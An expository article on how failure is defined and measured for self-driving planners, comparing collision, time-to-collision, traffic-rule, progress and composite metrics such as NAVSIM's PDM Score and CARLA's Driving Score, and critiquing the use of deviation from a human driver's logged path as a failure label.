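# Defining failure for a self-driving system, and why departure from human driving is a poor measure of it

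## What it means for a self-driving system to fail

A self-driving system is software that steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle using data from cameras and other sensors. Researchers count these systems' failures to compare them, and also try to predict failures a few seconds ahead so that the car or its driver can act in time. Both tasks require a rule for what counts as a failure. A crash is easy to classify, but most driving is harder because competent drivers do different things in the same situation. The rule a research team chooses therefore affects how many failures it finds and what its prediction model learns to detect.

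### Driving models and how researchers test them

The driving model, or planner, is the part of the software that turns sensor input into motion. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists its possible inputs: camera images, radar, laser range-finding, maps, the car's own speed and heading, and a route instruction such as "turn left". The planner outputs either a steering and throttle command or a planned path, which is a short series of timed points. VAD, a 2023 planner that several research groups have since tested, outputs six points covering the next three seconds.

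Most driving models learn by imitation. A person drives a car with sensors, a computer records the sensor data and the person's driving, and the model is then trained to follow the same path. The recorded path and controls make up the logged human drive. Researchers often also treat this drive as the correct answer when they test the model. But as Guan and colleagues point out, it is "one human driver's realization under one interaction history", and another driver, or the same one in more of a hurry, would have driven differently.

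In an open-loop test, researchers feed the recording to the model and score its plan against what the recording shows. A common score is the displacement error, the distance in metres between the planned path and the human one, which is called ADE when averaged over the points of the path. The plan never moves the car, so the next image, half a second later, comes from wherever the human drove. In a closed-loop test, the model's commands do move the car, nearly always in a simulator because a bad planner is dangerous on a real road. Bench2Drive, which *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes as the default closed-loop benchmark, runs 220 simulated routes with one awkward situation in each, and scores both how far the car gets and how it drives.

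Suppose a model drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb every second. In an open-loop test, the recording puts the car back on the human driver's path at every frame, so the error stays small. In a closed-loop test, the drift adds up, and after ten seconds the car is two metres off that path. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable but cannot measure accumulating errors, the reactions of other road users or recovery from mistakes. Closed-loop tests can measure these, but their results are only as good as the simulator.

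### What a failure predictor is for

A failure predictor is a second model that estimates, before the event, whether the driving model will fail. One use is handing control to a person. In today's driver-assistance systems, the human stays responsible throughout and has to notice trouble unaided, so a few seconds' warning would be useful, but it is hard to provide. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, gathered 1,793 moments from everyday driving when assistance disengaged and control went back to the driver. When they withheld the driver's inputs and cut the data off before the override began, every model they tried scored close to the base rate, roughly what guessing achieves.

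Predicted collision risk can also be used to slow the car down. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attached a predictor to the well-known planner UniAD and made the car brake to a standstill whenever the predicted risk was high. In a simulator of dangerous scenes, the collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%.

A predictor can also reject a plan before the car acts on it. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a verifier checks the planner's proposals against safety criteria, and a separate recovery policy takes over if none passes. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead uses forecasts of misbehaviour to save testing effort, by focusing simulated tests where a failure looks likely.

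### The general form of a failure definition

All these uses presuppose some definition of failure, and the definitions share a form. Take a situation I, which may be one camera frame, a few seconds of road or a whole trip, and a system S. A validity score V(I, S) is a number for how well S did in I. Choose a threshold θ and a time window T. Then:

S fails in I if V(I, S), measured over the window T, is below θ.

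If the metric measures something bad, such as metres of error, the inequality is reversed. *CorrectAD* (2025), a system for improving planners by working on their mistakes, counts a case as a failure if, at any step of the planned path, the distance between the car and another vehicle, a pedestrian or a barrier drops below a small value ε. Here V is the smallest distance, θ is ε, and T is the length of the plan.

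The notation comes from work on assessors. An assessor is an external model that predicts how another system will score on a particular example, by a chosen metric, before that system is used on it (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, 2025). One of the paper's illustrations is a self-driving car about to make a particular journey, with safety as the outcome to predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses nearly the same case and makes V a yes or no for whether the car arrived safely. V doesn't have to measure safety in this framework, and could instead be fuel consumption or an error in metres.

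Two examples show how far apart the choices can be. In a doctoral abstract, Martí-Pérez (2025), in *Predictability in Autonomous Driving Systems*, takes S to be a network that finds traffic signs and I to be a single camera frame. V is the overlap between the box the network draws and the box a human labeller drew: the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. Slide a box of the right size sideways by a quarter of its width and the score drops to 0.6, a success if θ is 0.5 and a failure if θ is 0.7. The assessor is to estimate this number from such things as location, speed, weather and image blur, before the detector handles the frame. (The abstract describes the set-up and gives no results yet.)

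The other example, from *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016), is a small drone that flew through dense forest using one forward camera. Its vision software mapped nearby obstacles, and its planner chose from 78 candidate paths, each five metres long. Here V was the share of candidate paths that the vision software correctly marked as clear or blocked, judged against data from a stereo camera. A second model learned to predict from the images alone when the vision software would do badly. If the predicted risk score passed 0.5, the drone stopped following its planned path and made short sideways movements until the view improved. With this check, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to step in. *Introspective Perception* also states that the target may be any metric that represents the chance of failure.

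That freedom means a score may not match what a passenger or pilot would call failure. A sign detector can draw its box a quarter-width off while the car still reads the speed limit correctly. A drone whose vision software gets 77 of 78 paths right has a V of almost 0.99, but it still hits a tree if it takes the path the software got wrong. Both scores measure a step that comes before any such failure, and whether they track failure has to be tested.

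### Why "this scene is a failure" is incomplete

If failure has this form, it is a property of a system, a situation, a metric, a threshold and a window taken together. A claim of failure that omits any of these is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical driving systems that all have the same average validity, 62.5%. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, and another's depends on how thick the fog is. A straight road in fog is therefore difficult for the second system but ordinary for the first.

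The metric matters at least as much. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) ran VAD over 5,119 recorded moments and applied several definitions of failure to the same plans. The failure rate was 31.37% when failure meant straying more than two metres on average from the human path or adding a collision the human had avoided. It was 15.26% when failure meant that the car would touch the edge of the road where the human had not, and 12.78% when it meant coming within a metre of another road user. For a second model, which draws lane maps from camera images, they changed only the error threshold. The model failed in 80.4% of frames with a tolerance of 0.3 metres of geometric error, and in 13.8% with a tolerance of 0.75 metres.

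### One scene under five metrics

A van is parked in a car's lane on a two-way street, with its rear 12 metres ahead of the car. An oncoming car is 120 metres away, travelling at 10 metres a second. In the recording, the human driver was moving at 5 metres a second (18 km/h), braked to a halt within two seconds and let the oncoming car pass. Given the same images, the driving model plans to keep its speed, steer gently across the centre line and pass the van without waiting.

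The table applies five metrics to the first three seconds. The thresholds are illustrative, except for the two-metre limit in the last row, which Advani and colleagues used.

| Metric | Failure if | The model passes | The human waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | the car touches anything | success | success |
| Traffic rules | the car breaks the local code | depends on the code and the centre line | success |
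| Progress | the car covers less than 10 m | success (15 m) | failure (5 m) |
| Comfort | acceleration in any direction exceeds 2 m/s² | success (about 1.5) | failure (2.5) |
| Distance from the human path | the average gap exceeds 2 m | failure (about 4.5 m) | success (0 m, by construction) |

The model fails outright only in the last row, because it went while the human stopped. Guan and colleagues describe the same problem at turns across traffic, where a car may reasonably wait, creep forward or go, but a score based on closeness to the recorded choice penalises the other two. In the progress and comfort rows, the human fails. Few people would say that a driver who gave way to oncoming traffic had failed, which suggests that the window or the thresholds are wrong for this scene.

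Some verdicts depend on the length of the window. Over thirty seconds, with a threshold of 50 metres, the human also makes enough progress, because the other car has passed after about twelve seconds. A driver who never pulls out, however, has no collisions but fails on progress over any long window. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the general point that behaviour that is safe for the vehicle need not get it to its destination.

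A short window can also miss a crash. If the approaching car is 60 metres away instead of 120 and neither car brakes, they meet after four seconds, with the model's car still alongside the van. The three-second plan ends before the collision, so it succeeds by the first row. An open-loop test would not determine what happens next either, because the recording shows how the other driver behaved towards a car that had stopped.

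The traffic-rules row stays open because the metric depends on the type of road marking, which a record of the car's motion does not contain. Crossing the line to get round an obstruction is legal if the line is broken, the way is clear and the code allows it, but it is a breach if the line is solid and the code makes no exception.

### False alarms and missed failures

A failure predictor can raise a false alarm when the driving model would not have failed, or miss a failure by raising no alarm before it. Precision is the share of alarms that are followed by a failure, and recall is the share of failures that are preceded by an alarm. Making the predictor more sensitive raises recall but usually lowers precision.

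On recordings of real driving, the better of Xiong and colleagues' two predictors caught half of the collisions in four planners' paths, with a precision between 46.5% and 63.1%. For every 50 collisions it caught, it raised about 29 to 58 false alarms. In the simulator of dangerous scenes, it caught half of UniAD's collisions with 95.0% precision, or about three false alarms for every 50 caught. Part of that gap probably reflects how common collisions were. About half of UniAD's samples in the simulator were collisions, so even random alarms would have been right about half the time.

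How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm that sends one more scene to the simulator only uses extra computing time, but one that stops a car on a motorway may cause an accident.

Both measures also depend on how failure is defined. Suppose a predictor raises an alarm as the car nears the parked van, with the oncoming car at its original distance of 120 metres. The alarm is correct and raises precision if failure means straying more than two metres from the human path, but it is false and lowers precision if failure means a collision.

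## Choosing the success metric

A research team has to choose a success metric before it can evaluate a failure predictor. The usual candidates are collision, at-fault collision, time-to-collision, leaving the road, breaking a traffic rule, completing the route, progress and comfort. Each captures something that others miss, and some need data that many recordings do not contain.

Most of the figures below come from two benchmarks. Bench2Drive has 220 closed-loop routes and runs in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. NAVSIM, from the 2024 paper of the same name, is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a path for the next four seconds. Software then moves a simulated car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result shows whether the plan would have hit anyone, although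 nobody in the scene reacts to the car.

### Collisions and fault

A collision metric records a failure when the car's outline overlaps another object's. It doesn't record one when the car passes five centimetres from a cyclist or never sets off. Without a severity threshold, it also counts a bump at walking pace the same as a crash at motorway speed. CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics*, written for an older version of the simulator, counts a collision with a vehicle only if the impact is large enough.

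A plain count of crashes includes those the car could not have prevented. A car moving at 15 metres a second, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres a second every second, needs about 14 metres to stop. If a test vehicle cuts across its lane 10 metres ahead, braking will not prevent a crash. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call it a false rejection when a test fails the car for such a crash. They argue that many test methods produce false rejections because they generate extreme situations without first working out what the vehicle can physically do.

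One remedy is to count only at-fault collisions, which requires a rule for assigning blame. NAVSIM uses a mostly geometric rule that ignores a collision if the car was standing still or another vehicle hit it from behind. The second exemption makes sense there because the traffic behind follows its recorded path and would hit any car that slowed down. But it also lets a planner brake hard with nothing ahead, cause a rear-end crash and keep its full collision score. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that what happens behind the car has little influence on the result.

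### Near misses and leaving the road

Time-to-collision detects some of the close calls that a collision count misses. Criticality Metrics' *Time To Collision (TTC)* defines it as the shortest time until the predicted distance between two road users reaches zero, or infinity if it never does. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind one travelling at 10 metres per second, has a time-to-collision of four seconds. NAVSIM predicts the car's motion by holding its speed and heading constant, and the plan fails if time-to-collision drops below a threshold at any point in the plan's four seconds.

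The weak part of time-to-collision is its prediction of how the cars will move. If one car follows two metres behind another and both are travelling at 30 metres a second, their time-to-collision is infinite, so the metric misses obvious tailgating. At junctions it tends to give false alarms, because a turning car appears to be heading for whatever is straight in front of it. Criticality Metrics warns that the measure loses much of its validity in most intersection scenarios.

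A road-departure metric compares the car's outline with a map of the drivable surface. It catches a missed bend or a mounted kerb even when nobody is there to be hit, but not a drift into the oncoming lane, which is drivable surface too. A map that is 20 centimetres out can make the metric record a failure on a tight corner. The older CARLA benchmark allowed for such errors by counting a departure only when a large enough area of the car was outside the road.

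### Traffic rules

A traffic-rule metric counts running a red light at an empty junction as a failure, while all the metrics above count it as a success. It misses legal but dangerous driving, such as travelling at the speed limit in thick fog. It also penalises breaches that most people would excuse, such as crossing a solid line to get round a fallen tree.

The main obstacle is data, because somebody has to record the state of each traffic light, the position of each stop line and the type of each lane marking, and link them to the lane the car is in. The original NAVSIM score leaves out stop signs and traffic lights. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extended version that adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane-keeping. *epdms metrics*, the Autoware Foundation's documentation for an open-source implementation of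 the extended score, lists the car's position, velocity, outline, route and lane map among the inputs. If any required component is unavailable, the software gives no total.

### Completion, progress and comfort

Route completion is the share of the planned route that the car covers. It detects cars that get lost or stuck but does not measure how they drove. It also needs a long closed-loop test, so a four-second scene is too short to measure it. CARLA ends a drive early if the car strays more than 30 metres from its route or takes no action for 180 seconds of simulated time.

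Over short windows, progress is the substitute metric. NAVSIM divides the distance the car covers along its route by an estimate of how far it could safely have gone. The estimate comes from a rule-based planner that knows the true position of everything in the scene. Suppose a human driver stops behind a parked van after 5 metres, but the planner would have passed the van and covered 20 metres in four seconds. The driver scores 0.25, even if waiting was sensible.

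Comfort metrics compare acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) with fixed limits, using only the planned path. They are a poor guide to failure. In NAVSIM, a baseline that holds its speed and heading constant gets 100% for comfort but 68% for avoiding at-fault collisions. Bench2Drive reports smoothness separately, and VAD scores 46.01 on it but completes only 15% of its routes successfully. The driving model in *TrajWAM* (Fang, Kezierbieke and colleagues, 2026) succeeds on 75% of the same routes but scores 15.27 for smoothness.

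The table lists what data each metric needs and gives an example of how often it registers a failure. The NAVSIM figures are for UniAD, and the route counts are for TrajWAM on Bench2Drive.

| Metric | Data needed besides the car's own motion | How often it marks a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a vehicle | outlines of all other vehicles over time | 13 of 220 routes (5.9%) |
| At-fault collision | the same for all objects, and a rule for blame | 2.2% to 4.4% of scenes |
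| Time-to-collision | the same, and predicted motion | 7.1% of scenes |
| Leaving the road | map of the drivable surface | 8.1% of scenes |
| Traffic rules | signals, signs, markings, right of way | red light: 1 of 190 completed routes |
| Route completion | a route and a closed-loop test | 30 of 220 routes (13.6%) |
| Progress | lane map and a reference planner | depends on the threshold (average score 78.8%) |
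| Comfort | none | almost no scenes |

The at-fault figure is a range because NAVSIM deducts only half a point for hitting a static object. UniAD lost 2.2% of the available points, so it could have had at-fault collisions in anywhere from 2.2% of scenes, if every deduction was a full point, to 4.4%, if every deduction was half a point.

### Responsibility and reasonable risk

Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology, argues that no measurement can settle what counts as a bad driving decision. It contrasts decisions with perception, where two observers will agree that the system made an error if it fails to detect a car ahead. The same observers may disagree about whether the self-driving car should have given way at a junction, and an accident afterwards makes it hard for either to judge the decision by what the driver could have known.

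Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides. A child might run out from between them, so the safest car would crawl, but no human drives that slowly because the street would jam. Mobileye concludes that society accepts a "reasonable risk" and that regulators should define it formally, as they already do in part when they set a speed limit. Once a definition exists, they should also set an acceptable average time between failures. The company suggests starting with the human level, which it puts at about 500,000 miles.

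Mobileye's definition is a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It makes assumptions about the worst that other road users may reasonably do, and uses them to set the distances the car must keep and how it must respond when a distance becomes too short. The company says that a car following these rules will never cause an accident. That claim depends on the assumptions and on accurate perception. If another driver does something worse than the model assumes, the car may still crash, but the definition doesn't count the car as the cause.

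The contrast with perception is also less clear than Mobileye suggests. Its argument treats a missed car as a perception error even if nobody hits it, but its statistics count only errors that inevitably lead to a crash. Still, the street example shows why a safety metric alone is inadequate, since the crawling car would pass it every time. Whether the definition of failure should include responsibility depends on the use. Including it suits a regulator who is comparing companies, but works poorly for a warning system, because the passenger wants to know about a coming crash whoever is to blame.

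### The PDM Score

Benchmarks have to strike the same balance between safety and usefulness, and they do it with a formula. NAVSIM's is the PDM Score, named after the Predictive Driver Model, the rule-based planner that first used it to choose between its own candidate paths:

PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC stands for "no at-fault collision". It is 1 if there is none, 0.5 if the car hits a static object, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. DAC, drivable-area compliance, is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 otherwise. TTC is 1 if the time-to-collision stays above the threshold, and C is 1 if the ride stays within the comfort limits. Otherwise, each is 0. EP is the progress ratio, from 0 to 1.

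A plan with no faults and a progress of 0.9 scores 1 × 1 × (5 + 2 + 4.5) / 12, or about 0.96. If the plan hits a pedestrian, NC is 0, which makes the total 0. The same plan scores 0.79 if the ride is uncomfortable and 0.54 if there is a near miss. A plan that stays put when it could have moved has a progress of 0 and scores 7/12, or 0.58, slightly more than the plan that makes good progress with one near miss.

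*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) counts a PDM Score of zero as a catastrophic failure. The planner DiffusionDrive had 653 failures in 12,146 scenes (5.4%), and it left the road in 448 scenes. After Sural and Rajkumar added safety terms to its training and a check on its plans, failures fell to 340 (2.8%) and road departures to 154. The average PDM Score rose only from 88.1 to 90.3 out of 100, so the average alone shows little of the change. *DriveSafer* also lists driving in a direction other than the instructed one as a cause of a zero. The formula above has no term for that, and *ReactDrive* (2026), which uses the default weights, reports direction separately. Anyone who uses zeros as failure labels should therefore check which version of the score produced them.

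The benchmark scores each scene separately and then averages the scores, which can give a different result from averaging the subscores first. Putting the average subscores of TransFuser, another planner, into the formula gives 0.80, but its actual score is 0.84. The actual score is higher because failures overlap. A plan that hits a car usually fails on time-to-collision as well, and a scene's score can't fall below zero.

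The choice of scenes also affects what the scores mean. *NAVSIM* excludes every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8, partly to remove faulty annotations. A driver who fails on time-to-collision can score at most 0.58, so this selection guarantees the human's perfect record on collisions, road departures and time-to-collision in the remaining scenes. The filter would also remove the parked-van scene if the reference planner passed the van, because the waiting driver, with a progress of 0.25 and no other faults, would score 0.69.

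### The Driving Score

Closed-loop tests in CARLA use a different composite. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplies the share of the route completed, R, by a penalty for each infraction:

Driving Score = R × p₁ × p₂ × …

The penalty p is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 1 × 0.60 = 0.60. A car that drives perfectly for 55% of the route and then stops scores 0.55 × 1 = 0.55. The car that crashed gets the higher score, which may be defensible for ranking driving software but hardly matches what a passenger means by success.

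Repeated infractions had the opposite effect. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once in every tenth of the route. Its score is 0.060 after the first tenth and 0.072 after the second, but then it falls, and by the end of the route it is 0.006. The best strategy for such a car is to stop after two tenths. CARLA reported that teams had found this out and were looking for the best moment to quit instead of improving their software. From March 2025, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* therefore replaced the product with a gentler penalty:

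penalty = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

Here n is the number of infractions of one kind and c is the weight for that kind, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle. The car in the example now scores 0.083 after two tenths of the route and 0.125 at the end, so continuing raises its score. A full route with one collision scores 1/1.7, or about 0.59, which is still higher than the 0.55 for the clean drive that stops at 55%.

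Researchers who test on the same routes can still score slow driving differently. Wang and colleagues explain that one protocol multiplies the Driving Score by a penalty each time the car fails to maintain a minimum speed. The other counts slow driving in a separate efficiency score and allows more time for the route. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 out of 100 under the first protocol and 73.86 under the second.

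### The same drives with different failure rates

A composite score can be turned into a failure rate only after someone decides what counts as success, and Fang and colleagues give enough detail to show how that decision affects the rate. Their model drove all 220 Bench2Drive routes once and reached the destination on 190. On the other 30, it strayed from the route 12 times, ran out of time 12 times and got blocked 5 times, and the driving software crashed once. If failure means not arriving, the failure rate is 30/220, or 13.6%.

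Under the strict success rule, the car must arrive without any infraction other than driving below the minimum speed. Of the 220 drives, 166 qualify, so the failure rate is 54/220, or 24.5%. Of the 24 drives that account for the difference, nine involved a deviation from the route, eight a collision with a vehicle and five a departure from the permitted lanes. In the remaining two, the car ran a red light or hit part of the scenery.

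The gap between the two rates is larger than chance would easily explain. With 220 routes, Fang and colleagues put the 95% interval for strict success at 69.4% to 80.7%, which corresponds to a failure rate of 19.3% to 30.6%. The rate for failing to arrive falls outside that range, although the driving was the same.

The exemption for slow driving is easy to overlook. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes success on Bench2Drive as reaching the destination in time without traffic violations, and Wang and colleagues describe it as finishing without any infractions. Neither mentions minimum speed. A predictor trained on strict-success labels would not learn to treat holding up traffic as a failure if the car still arrives within the time limit.

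### Hard gates, weighted sums and ranked rules

The PDM Score multiplies a weighted sum of three terms by NC and DAC. Within the sum, a gain on one term can offset a loss on another. NC and DAC can each reduce the total to zero, so no amount of progress makes up for failing either one.

Moving a term from one group to the other can change how plans rank. If road departure were a fourth term in the sum, with a weight of 5, a plan that cuts across the pavement and makes full progress would score 12/17, and so would a plan that stays on the road without moving. With the gate, the first scores 0 and the second 0.58. The Driving Score also multiplies its factors, but a factor of 0.60 for a collision only reduces the score, by as much as leaving 40% of the route undriven, whereas a failed gate sets it to zero.

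Hard gates cannot rank bad outcomes, since a tyre five centimetres over the road edge and a head-on crash both score zero. This is a drawback because sometimes every available outcome is bad.

A ranking of rules avoids both problems. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes one developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a number r(x) for how badly x breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, y breaks some higher-ranked rule more badly than x. When every rule has its own rank, outcomes are compared on the top rule first and on each lower rule only if they tie on all the rules above it, as in alphabetical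 order.

In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car is moving too fast to stop before an obstacle. It can hit the obstacle or swerve across a double solid line. Avoiding collisions ranks above respecting the line, so the car should swerve. But if an oncoming vehicle is in the other lane, both choices end in a crash. Censi and colleagues then split the collision rule in two, ranking the avoidance of crashes that are the car's own fault above the avoidance of those that a third party causes. Under these rules, the car should stay in its lane and hit the obstacle.

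The order can also be partial. Suppose a car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. If the top rule is to avoid getting stuck, stopping is the worst option. The choice between the other two depends on whether lane-keeping outranks clearance, and a rulebook may not rank those two rules against each other. A company can rank them later, or differently for each country, without changing the existing priorities.

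When rules are strictly ranked, the smallest difference on a high rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. If the top rule measures the risk of a collision, and not only collisions that happen, the car that crawls along the residential street in Mobileye's example ranks best. To avoid this, the top rule needs a threshold below which all risks count as equal.

A rulebook also only compares outcomes, while a failure label has to be yes or no. One way to get a label is to choose a rank and count a failure whenever the car breaks a rule at or above that rank, unless every alternative would have broken a rule ranked above the one it broke. This excuses the swerve across the double line, but applying it requires simulating the alternatives.

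### Choosing thresholds

Censi and colleagues use a speed limit of 45 km/h to show how a threshold loses information. Under a yes-or-no rule, a car that does 46 km/h for one second and a car that does 90 km/h for thirty seconds both simply count as breaking the limit. The time spent above the limit is 1 second for the first car and 30 seconds for the second. Multiplying this time by the highest excess speed gives 1 and 1,350. It therefore makes sense to store the graded value and apply the threshold afterwards, since another team may need a different threshold.

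A threshold can be too strict, like the two-metre limit in the parked-van scene, or too loose, which leads to what Li and colleagues call false acceptance. They describe a test in which the light ahead is green and the car can go through without changing its speed. Both a careful system and one that ignores traffic lights pass. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the situation never requires the car to do anything. The remedy is a test in which the light turns red.

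Li and colleagues also distinguish observed violations from risk inferred from an indicator such as time-to-collision. A collision in the simulator is observed directly, but a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds is a failure only if that threshold is right for the road, the speed and the car's brakes.

### The trade between safety and progress

Adjusting thresholds will not remove the conflict between safety and progress. For example, Xiong and colleagues cut UniAD's collisions by using emergency stops, which would score worse under a metric that included progress.

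Wang and colleagues see this trade-off in the results of SafeDrive, which had the best safety subscores of the eight planners they compared. It ranked third on the PDM Score but fifth on the Driving Score, and they attribute the lower rank to penalties for slow driving and running out of time. This explanation is doubtful because VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt made less progress than SafeDrive in NAVSIM (82.3 and 81.8 against 84.3) yet had higher Driving Scores. The comparison also used the protocol that excludes slow driving from the Driving Score. Running out of time may still have contributed, but the subscores alone do not show that caution was the cause.

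A team that combines safety and progress in one number has to state how much progress it would give up for a given gain in safety. It is safer to report the two separately as well, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a falling failure rate comes from better driving or from the car waiting more.

### A procedure for choosing the metric

The choice of success metric is easier to defend if a team follows a fixed order of steps to make it. One example is a team that wants to warn the person supervising a driver-assistance system.

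1. **Name the decision that the label will serve.** Here it is whether to alert the driver now. Fault is irrelevant to that, so the team should count every collision. A team that ranks suppliers would have reason to count only at-fault ones.

2. **List the harms, including those of doing nothing.** Collisions, near misses and road departures belong on the list, and so does stopping in a live motorway lane. Discomfort probably does not, because few drivers want an alarm for a jerky ride.

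3. **Rank the harms.** Those that nothing can compensate for become gates, so that one of them is enough for a failure. The team can leave the rest as graded scores, or drop them if they would not change the decision.

4. **Set the thresholds and the window.** Physical quantities are a better basis than round numbers. If a driver needs several seconds to take over, a one-second window is useless. The team should also compute the failure rate at a stricter and a looser threshold, to see how much depends on the choice.

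5. **Check cases near the threshold by hand.** Someone should watch perhaps fifty moments that only just count as failures and fifty that only just do not. Some of the failures will turn out to be errors in the map or in the outlines of other vehicles, and some will be crashes that no driver could have avoided. If the label is wrong for the same reason again and again, the team should change the rule and relabel all the data, because correcting only the cases someone happened to watch would leave the same mistake in the rest.

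## Treating departure from the human driver as failure

A recording of human driving seems to make that procedure unnecessary, because a team can use it to define failure without listing or ranking harms. The recording contains an action for every moment, so the team can treat whatever the person did as correct and count the model as failing whenever it would have done something very different. In the general definition, V is then the gap between the model's output and the human's, and θ is the largest gap the team accepts.

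### The 2018 failure predictor

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) used this definition in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, which they believed to be the first attempt to predict the failures of automated driving models. They wanted the car to warn its driver shortly before it reached a situation in which it could not make a reliable decision. To do this, they predicted "scene drivability", which is how easy a scene is for a particular driving model, and gave it two levels, safe and hazardous.

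Their driving model was deliberately simple. Four times a second, it took the four latest frames from a roof camera, along with the car's recent speed and steering, and output a speed and a steering wheel angle. The data came from about 150,000 driving sequences in Switzerland, in which the car also logged its speed, steering wheel angle and GPS position.

Write A and S for the human's steering wheel angle and speed at one moment, and Â and Ŝ for the model's. With a threshold Tₐ for steering and Tₛ for speed, the model fails at that moment if

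|A − Â| ≥ Tₐ or |S − Ŝ| ≥ Tₛ.

Earlier warnings are more useful, so a scene is labeled hazardous if the model fails at any moment from now until two seconds later. At four samples a second, the label is a logical OR over nine moments, so hazardous scenes are more common than failing moments. If each moment had a 10% chance of being a failure, independently of the others, 61% of scenes would be hazardous. The real increase is smaller, because a model that gets a bend wrong now will probably still get it wrong a quarter of a second later.

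Hecker and colleagues split the recordings into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on the first part, then ran it on the second and used its errors there as labels to train the failure predictor. They tested both on the third part. A model does better on recordings it has trained on than on new ones, so labels made from the driving model's own training data would contain too few failures. The same precaution makes sense under any other definition of failure.

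On the test data, the driving model's steering differed from the human's by 3.66° on average, compared with 4.15° for an earlier camera-based model. Its speed differed by 0.15 metres a second, or about half a kilometre an hour. The team trained a separate predictor for each of three pairs of thresholds, always for the same driving model: 5° and 2 km/h, 7° and 3 km/h, and 10° and 5 km/h. The strictest steering threshold is not far above the average error, so small differences probably decide many of its labels.

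### What the "safety gain" counts

To test the predictors, Hecker and colleagues supposed that a human takes over for a fixed share of the driving, in the scenes the predictor rates most hazardous. They compared this with a baseline that hands over the same share at regular intervals. The table gives the "safety gain" over the baseline for three shares of manual driving. The last column is an inference, explained below.

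| Thresholds | Gain at 10% manual | Gain at 25% manual | Gain at 40% manual | Failures left at 25% manual (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° and 2 km/h | +6.9% | +19.0% | +34.9% | 63% |
| 7° and 3 km/h | +23.1% | +64.7% | +116.2% | 46% |
| 10° and 5 km/h | +52.5% | +153.7% | +349.9% | 30% |

The paper gives no formula for its reported gain of 349.9%. The figure cannot mean that the predictor removes 349.9% more failures than the baseline does. The baseline, a human who drives 40% of the time at regular intervals, removes about 40% of the failures, so the predictor would have to remove 180% of them.

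The numbers fit a ratio of the failures left by the baseline to those left by the predictor, though this is only the most plausible reading. With 40% manual driving, the baseline leaves 60% of the failures. If the predictor leaves 13.3%, the baseline leaves 4.5 times as many, which is a gain of 350%. On this reading, the predictor with the loosest thresholds removes 41%, 70% and 87% of the failures at manual shares of 10%, 25% and 40%. These values rise steadily and stay below 100%. The paper also graphs the percentage reduction in failures, which cannot exceed 100%, so the graph and the gains must measure different things.

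The gains grow as the thresholds loosen. Hecker and colleagues suggest that noise in the recorded steering and speed affects the strictest labels too much. That may be right, but the change in the base rate of hazardous scenes would produce a similar pattern. If half of all scenes are hazardous under the strict thresholds, a human who takes over a quarter of the scenes can remove at most half of the failures, even with a perfect predictor. If 20% are hazardous under the loose thresholds, a perfect predictor removes every failure with the same amount of manual driving. The three rows therefore do not show which label is easier to predict.

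Most importantly, the failures in the table are deviations from the human driver. The paper says that its alerts reduce the risk of collisions, but the experiment contained no collisions, real or simulated. The experiment showed that one network can predict where another will differ from a human driver, which was a new result in 2018. It could not show whether those differences were dangerous, because the test used the same kind of label as the training.

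### Why researchers use the label

The label takes very little work to produce. Once the driving model has run on a recording, a computer labels every frame except those in the last two seconds by subtracting one set of numbers from another. The team doesn't need a simulator, a crash or an annotator, and if it changes its driving model, it can relabel everything overnight.

The alternatives all need more data or work than comparing a model with a recording of a human driver. A collision rule such as the one in *CorrectAD* requires the position of every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and barrier. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, a collection of unusual driving scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, point out that such positions are hard to obtain for things like a flock of birds. They instead had trained raters watch each 20-second scene, pick the critical moment, choose three possible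 paths and mark each for safety, legality, reaction time, unnecessary braking and efficiency. Testing on the road is even slower, and Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) write in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that researchers compare models with recordings because road testing is expensive and dangerous.

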